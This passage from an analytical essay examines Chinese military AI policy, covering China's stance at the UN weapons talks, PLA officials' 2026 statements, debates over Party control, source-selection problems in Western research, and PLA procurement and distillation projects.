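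In a working paper of November 2025, China called the convention the most appropriate forum for these discussions and stressed decisions by consensus. A year later, the convention's review conference failed to open treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status unsettled. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. China's proposed ban has therefore not been adopted.

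### What officials said in 2026

The Foreign Ministry also led China's delegation to the third summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February. The delegation was headed by Li Chijiang, deputy head of the ministry's arms control department. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing declaration, and that China and the United States did not. China had signed the call to action in The Hague three years earlier. Jin Liang of Beijing Daily attributed China's refusal to sign to the declaration's vague language about "responsible use" and its lack of measures to offset the lead of the countries that developed the technology first. Jin added that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems.

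On 11 March, a reporter asked MND spokesperson Senior Colonel Jiang Bin about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI and had used AI tools extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let its model be used in mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare. Jiang replied that letting algorithms decide who lives or dies erodes accountability and could one day make the world of the film *The Terminator* real.

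Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports Jiang as also calling for all relevant weapon systems to be under human control. That clause appears only in English. The Chinese version of the ministry's bilingual text calls only for military AI to be led by humans (由人主导). The extra words are a stock phrase from the Foreign Ministry's papers, so the difference probably isn't sinister. But an analyst who quotes the English text is quoting a firmer commitment than the ministry gave its Chinese readers. In both languages, Jiang objected to AI affecting war decisions "excessively", which leaves room for it to affect them substantially.

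At the ministry's regular press conference on 30 July, shortly after China hosted the World AI Conference, a reporter asked Jiang about some analysts' belief that China was rallying developing countries behind Chinese-led rules for military AI to restrain American research. According to Xinhua, Jiang opposed stretching the concept of national security, turning AI into a political tool or a weapon, and starting a new arms race. Jiang described China as a provider of "international public goods" but did not address the claim about restraining American research.

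In July, meanwhile, Xi Jinping called on the PLA to make wider use of unmanned and intelligent technology, improve its networked information systems and gradually build an intelligentized military system. He also wanted decisive progress towards the goals set for the PLA's centenary in 2027. In early August Chen Xi, another MND spokesperson, repeated the aim of gradually building such a system and promised to speed up the supply of advanced combat capabilities. RT en Español, the Spanish service of Russia's state broadcaster, reported both statements in *China acelerará la integración de la IA en sus Fuerzas Armadas* (2026).

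Defence Minister Dong Jun spoke on 16 September at the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing, China's main annual meeting for foreign defence officials. Speaking for the ministry, he called for cooperation on AI, outer space and the deep sea, and warned against exclusive blocs and a "zero-sum mindset", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead*. Delegates came from nearly 100 countries and regions, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). The forum turned 20 this year (Feng and Shen, 2026, *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum*). It was started by the China Association for Military Science, a learned society attached to AMS.

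### Whose control, and against whom

Metcalf argues that when PLA authors write of human control, they also mean control by the Party. PLA writing on military ethics is openly political, and good conduct in it begins with following the Party. An officer who hands a weapon over to software gives up some of the control that the Party demands, so the PLA has to reconcile autonomous weapons with obedience to the Party.

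None of the articles on AI ethics in Metcalf's survey mention the Party. Metcalf acknowledges this and suggests that the Party's role may be implicit. That is possible, but the argument is hard to test if silence about the Party counts as evidence for it. The reasons given in the articles would be familiar to Western military lawyers, and Hong appealed explicitly to the law of war.

A broader study, *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), gives the argument better support. It examined official, military and academic sources and found that three principles define the Chinese debate: Party-led human control, ethical standards based on national sovereignty, and the deliberate use of ambiguity.

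However, the Party can keep control of weapons without having a person judge each strike, for example through a headquarters that can recall every drone. Giving a lieutenant a veto over each strike would add human control, but also one more person whose loyalty the Party has to secure. If Party control matters most to China, it is likely to care more about being able to stop a weapon than about approving each shot, and the 2022 working paper has that emphasis. This is only weak evidence that Party control is the motive, because any military that wanted freedom to use autonomous weapons might prefer the same rule.

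The official texts more clearly show China's concern for sovereignty and its use of ambiguity. The 2021 paper calls on countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms", and the 2022 paper leaves safeguards for acceptable weapons to each government. Both also appeal to the common values of humanity, so China still uses universal language. The ambiguity lets China support a ban in Geneva without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

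Critics who see the ministry's position as aimed at Washington have some good evidence. Jiang's March statement answered a question about American conduct, and a rule against "absolute" advantage would most constrain whichever country is ahead. The ministry may have chosen a convenient moment to repeat its position, but China was already using that language in 2021, long before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The rule could also be a good one even if it suits China's interests.

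China replies that restraint and modernization are compatible. In A Coruña, Li Chijiang called intelligentization a major trend in armed forces worldwide. Li said China would pursue it according to its security needs while staying out of an arms race and keeping its policy transparent. Xi's July call does not contradict this, because China never promised to stop building autonomous weapons. It excluded development and production from the ban it supported in 2018, and in 2022 it classed highly autonomous weapons as acceptable under human control. But China's papers define neither an "arms race" nor "absolute military advantage", so almost any pace of building would count as restraint.

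## What these writings reveal about policy and practice

Foreign researchers cannot read everything that Chinese authors publish on military AI, so their findings depend on how they select sources. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found that most of the Chinese experts it cites feared AI would encourage pre-emptive strikes and make escalation harder to control. Wang and colleagues, at the American research organization RAND, found little about escalation in PLA publications from January 2024 to July 2025.

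Opinion may have changed between the two studies, but their searches would probably have given different results anyway. Bresnick searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for titles and abstracts that paired AI with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons", "strategic stability" or "weapon". Three of those four terms lead to articles about escalation. Wang and colleagues reviewed 16 journals, PLA Daily and state television. Most of the journals were technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an engineer writing about missile guidance has no particular reason to discuss how a crisis might spread.

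### Whether the authors speak for the institution

Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), written for the Center for a New American Security, introduced many English-speaking readers to the PLA's literature on AI. Kania treated writing by senior officers and by scholars at AMS and the PLA's universities as a guide to the PLA's thinking as a whole. Some later work did the same. For example, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) reconstructed "the PLA concept of intelligent warfare" from articles by Chinese writers.

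Other analysts see experts arguing with one another. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, describes a debate within the PLA over how much AI will change warfare, with the answer depending on how far the technology develops. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, call the theorists' writings "not authoritative", though a valuable glimpse of what the PLA may be thinking. They note that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan. Three years later, Bresnick found that the PLA still had not released official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war.

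This favours the second reading, because scholars can't be explaining an official concept that doesn't exist. The PLA may have a secret concept, and some authors may know it, but outsiders would then have no way to tell which articles reflect it.

Bresnick's sample also shows how mixed the authorship is. The search covered 2020 to 2022 and found 130 relevant articles. Bresnick read them all, then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote only 20 of these. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Of the other 11, eight gave no affiliation, two came from companies without clear military links and one came from a ministry. NUDT is the most common author affiliation, with 14. AMS is not among the seven institutions listed, each of which has at least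 four, so the study is much better evidence of opinion at NUDT than at AMS.

The 59 articles describe problems with trust in AI systems, data, cybersecurity, sensors, communications, technical standards and testing. American officers would recognize most of these, but some of the complaints about data are more specific to China. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy write that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Others note that China has not fought a war in over four decades. Its exercises are less intense than combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in battle.

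The authors worry that drones produce more video than military communication links can carry, and that long-range underwater links may be impossible. Several want common standards because developers now work in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Even with common standards, nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

Some of these assessments come from outside the military. The harshest account of Chinese sensors comes from the vice-chairman of a sensor industry alliance, who wants the government to fund sensor companies. The judgement that China's military AI is "still in its infancy" comes from a laboratory at Tsinghua, a civilian university.

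Bresnick acknowledges that civilian authors may not know what the PLA has, that PLA authors may not know either, and that those who do probably can't publish it. Censors may also remove articles, and authors may censor themselves. Bresnick therefore makes no claim about how much influence these authors have. More debatably, Bresnick counts a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that the author thinks the PLA is weak in it, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. This inference is often sensible, but researchers also recommend the technologies they work on.

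Even finding out where an author works can be difficult. Wang and colleagues place Lu, Wang and Geng, who wrote a 2025 PLA Daily article on AI in combat, at the Strategic Consultation Center of AMS and, a few pages later, in a heavy combined-arms brigade of the Eastern Theater Command. The discrepancy matters because an adviser's forecast is a different kind of evidence from a combat unit's account of what it needs. Reorganizations also make affiliations harder to track. In June 2025 NUDT's College of Information and Communication became a separate university under the Information Support Force, the PLA's network branch, so its staff presumably no longer publish as NUDT authors.

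An idea from an AMS or NUDT article has been officially adopted if its wording later appears in a binding regulation or training syllabus, but outsiders can check this only when the PLA publishes the full text. Until then, an author's position is a better guide to an article's weight than the name of the institution. Liu Guozhi, who promoted "overtaking on the curve", ran a CMC commission, so his argument carried more weight than the same argument would from an NUDT lecturer.

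### How much is borrowed from the United States

Much of the vocabulary in these texts is American. The "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, is a US military term, and the four-step command cycle comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Jinghan Zeng (2025) argues that the influence goes well beyond vocabulary, and that Chinese strategists treat the United States as a rival, a benchmark for China's progress and a model to copy.

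Zeng collected every article in CNKI with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in its title, which gave 140 articles from 1988 to 2022. Most of the authors worked at Chinese military institutes, universities and companies. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and by word count it appears more often than all other countries combined.

The timing is also consistent with American influence. The first article, from 1988, discussed American decision-support software and urged China to start studying the subject. Little followed until 2015, after the Pentagon announced the Third Offset in late 2014, a strategy for keeping its military lead through new technology, including AI. AlphaGo's victories and two White House reports on AI came in 2016, and China's State Council issued a national AI plan in July 2017. Zeng cites analysts, including Kania, who found that the plan closely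 resembled the American documents in its aims and details.

The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University, who co-wrote it, warned in another article the same year that an army falling behind in intelligentization might never catch up. Hu later co-wrote the 2025 essay insisting on human control of AGI.

Zeng's evidence shows that Chinese authors watch the United States closely, but not that they borrow from it. Fifty of the articles do not mention the country. A word count does not distinguish between a programme that an author wants to copy and one that the author rejects. Selecting articles by title probably also favours general surveys, which tend to review foreign armies, over technical papers. AlphaGo came from a London laboratory, although an American company owned it. Chinese authors also use American examples partly because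 the Pentagon publishes far more about its budgets, plans and tests than the PLA does.

Foreign examples can also let a PLA author raise a worry without criticizing the PLA. An officer who wrote that Chinese drone networks were easy to hack would embarrass superiors and might reveal a secret. Writing about hacked American drones avoids both problems, and readers can infer that Chinese drones face the same danger. Bresnick describes a similar case in the journal *Foreign Affairs Review*, where PLA-affiliated authors used a 2011 cyberattack on American Predator and Reaper drones at a base in Nevada to argue that even the most advanced militaries remain vulnerable, as the PLA presumably does too.

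An article by Shi Haiming and colleagues at NUDT, which Wang and colleagues quote, can be read in the same way. It warns that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action by an "individual hegemonic country", plainly the United States. But the argument applies to any country, and China would also have less reason to hold back if it had such weapons.

Metcalf reads citations of foreign ethicists as an indirect expression of this concern. Zeng does not make that argument, and reads the references to America as signs of admiration and anxiety. Some writers may also have a commercial interest in making such references. Wang Li, who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up" with American plans for military AI, worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes military electronics.

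Some authors do criticize the PLA directly. The Dalian authors complained about paper records. In 2022 Li Hao and Du Yanbo, whose institution Zeng does not give, warned that hasty adoption of AI could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Zeng found such caution rare, but it shows that authors can sometimes voice worries about the PLA without presenting them as foreign problems. An author's recommendations can help show whether a paper about a foreign military is really about China. A paper on hacked American drones that ends with a call for better Chinese encryption is probably about China, while one that ends with ways to attack American drones probably isn't. The best evidence of borrowing would be an idea that appears in a dated American document and later, with similar wording, in a Chinese one.

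### From articles to equipment

Before soldiers can use a system that a scholar has described, the PLA usually has to ask someone to supply it, engineers have to build a prototype, and units have to receive it and train with it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), a second CSET study, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, targeting, communications and cyber operations.

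The PLA wanted software that could predict social unrest from news and social media, recognize submarines from sonar data and help commanders allocate resources. It also requested a deepfake system that could replace faces in videos. The researchers attribute the interest in decision support partly to perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. The PLA calls these weaknesses the "five incapables", meaning that many officers struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises.

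The PLA's requests match the scholars' complaints better than their grander predictions. Scholars in the 2024 study worried about undersea sensors, communications within drone swarms, and combining data from different sensors, and the PLA later asked for help with all three. The scholars may have had some influence, or these problems may have been common knowledge. Other requests have little to do with the journal literature. Several were for tools to check phones or online activity for gambling and VPN use, possibly among the PLA's own personnel.

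A request shows that some part of the PLA wanted a product, not that anyone delivered it. Most of these requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests trials and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system, and classified purchases are missing. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers withhold references to individual requests, so others can't easily check their reading. Their descriptions of the requests don't name AMS or NUDT as the buyer. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* likewise describes requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, which are also evidence of demand rather than use.

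Wang and colleagues come closer to practice because they compared journal articles with news reports of AI in use. Their sample leans towards NUDT because they also reviewed all the journal publications of its College of Intelligence Science. For many articles, they could see only an abstract or summary. They found many reports of units using AI in logistics, education and training, but found that PLA publications discussed speeding up the command cycle and coordinating many AI-controlled machines only as concepts.

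Reuters looked at a different kind of research, on distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs so that it acquires some of the larger model's abilities and can run on modest hardware. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on the agency's review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Over 60 of the papers came from an analysis by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, the Washington institute that publishes China Brief. Reuters checked these and found about two dozen more cases. Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a fuller text of the story, and Cheung published a separate account, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026).

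The table shows how far some of the best-documented projects had got.

| Project | Institution | Stage | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of more than 80 aircraft at once, over more than 200 miles | PLA buyer, not named | Request, 2023–24 | Probasco and colleagues |
| A smaller image model that lets drones analyse video when communications fail | NUDT | Research paper, 2024 | Aaj TV |
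| Small models that summarize software code almost as well as GPT-3.5 | PLA Unit 96941 | Research models, 2025 | Cheung |
| Target recognition on tactical hardware, with drones, ships and unmanned submarines | AMS | Simulated operations, 2026 | Aaj TV |
| One operator controlling more than 200 drones | NUDT | Test on real drones, shown on state television in January 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
| Warehouse management with AI | Local army, navy and air force units | In use, by the PLA's own account | Wang and colleagues |

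The AMS and NUDT projects in the Reuters review involve distillation, but Reuters names no American model in connection with either. Distilling a laboratory's own large model to fit on a drone is ordinary engineering. The NUDT work does address the problem of fragile communications links, described in the articles Bresnick reviewed, because a drone that can interpret its own video depends less on such a link. The swarm test goes further than the conceptual articles, but a televised demonstration does not show that any unit can do the same under enemy jamming. The battalion command assistant is at a similar stage.

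The clearest military use of an American model comes from Unit 96941. Its researchers thought outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. Aaj TV describes the unit as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, but Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force. Three of the notes in Cheung's article appear to be swapped, so anyone tracing a claim to its paper has to match the two by subject.

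In an earlier case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at AMS, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, an American model, for military intelligence work. Meta lets people download Llama, so the researchers could modify it directly and did not need to distil it. The report was evidence of a prototype, not of a system in service. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it "very likely" that models from Meta and OpenAI were among those in use for such work. It also found PLA patent applications for systems that would process satellite imagery and write intelligence reports, but a patent application describes a design, which the PLA may never build.

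Contract awards would show which requests led to purchases, and reports from exercises would show whether ordinary units use the results. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing field tests, exercises and deployments with the journals to measure how often published ideas reach the force. Such a comparison would have to allow for delay, because Cheung estimates that one to two years pass between the work and its publication. By the time a prototype appears in a journal, the PLA may have issued it to units or abandoned it.
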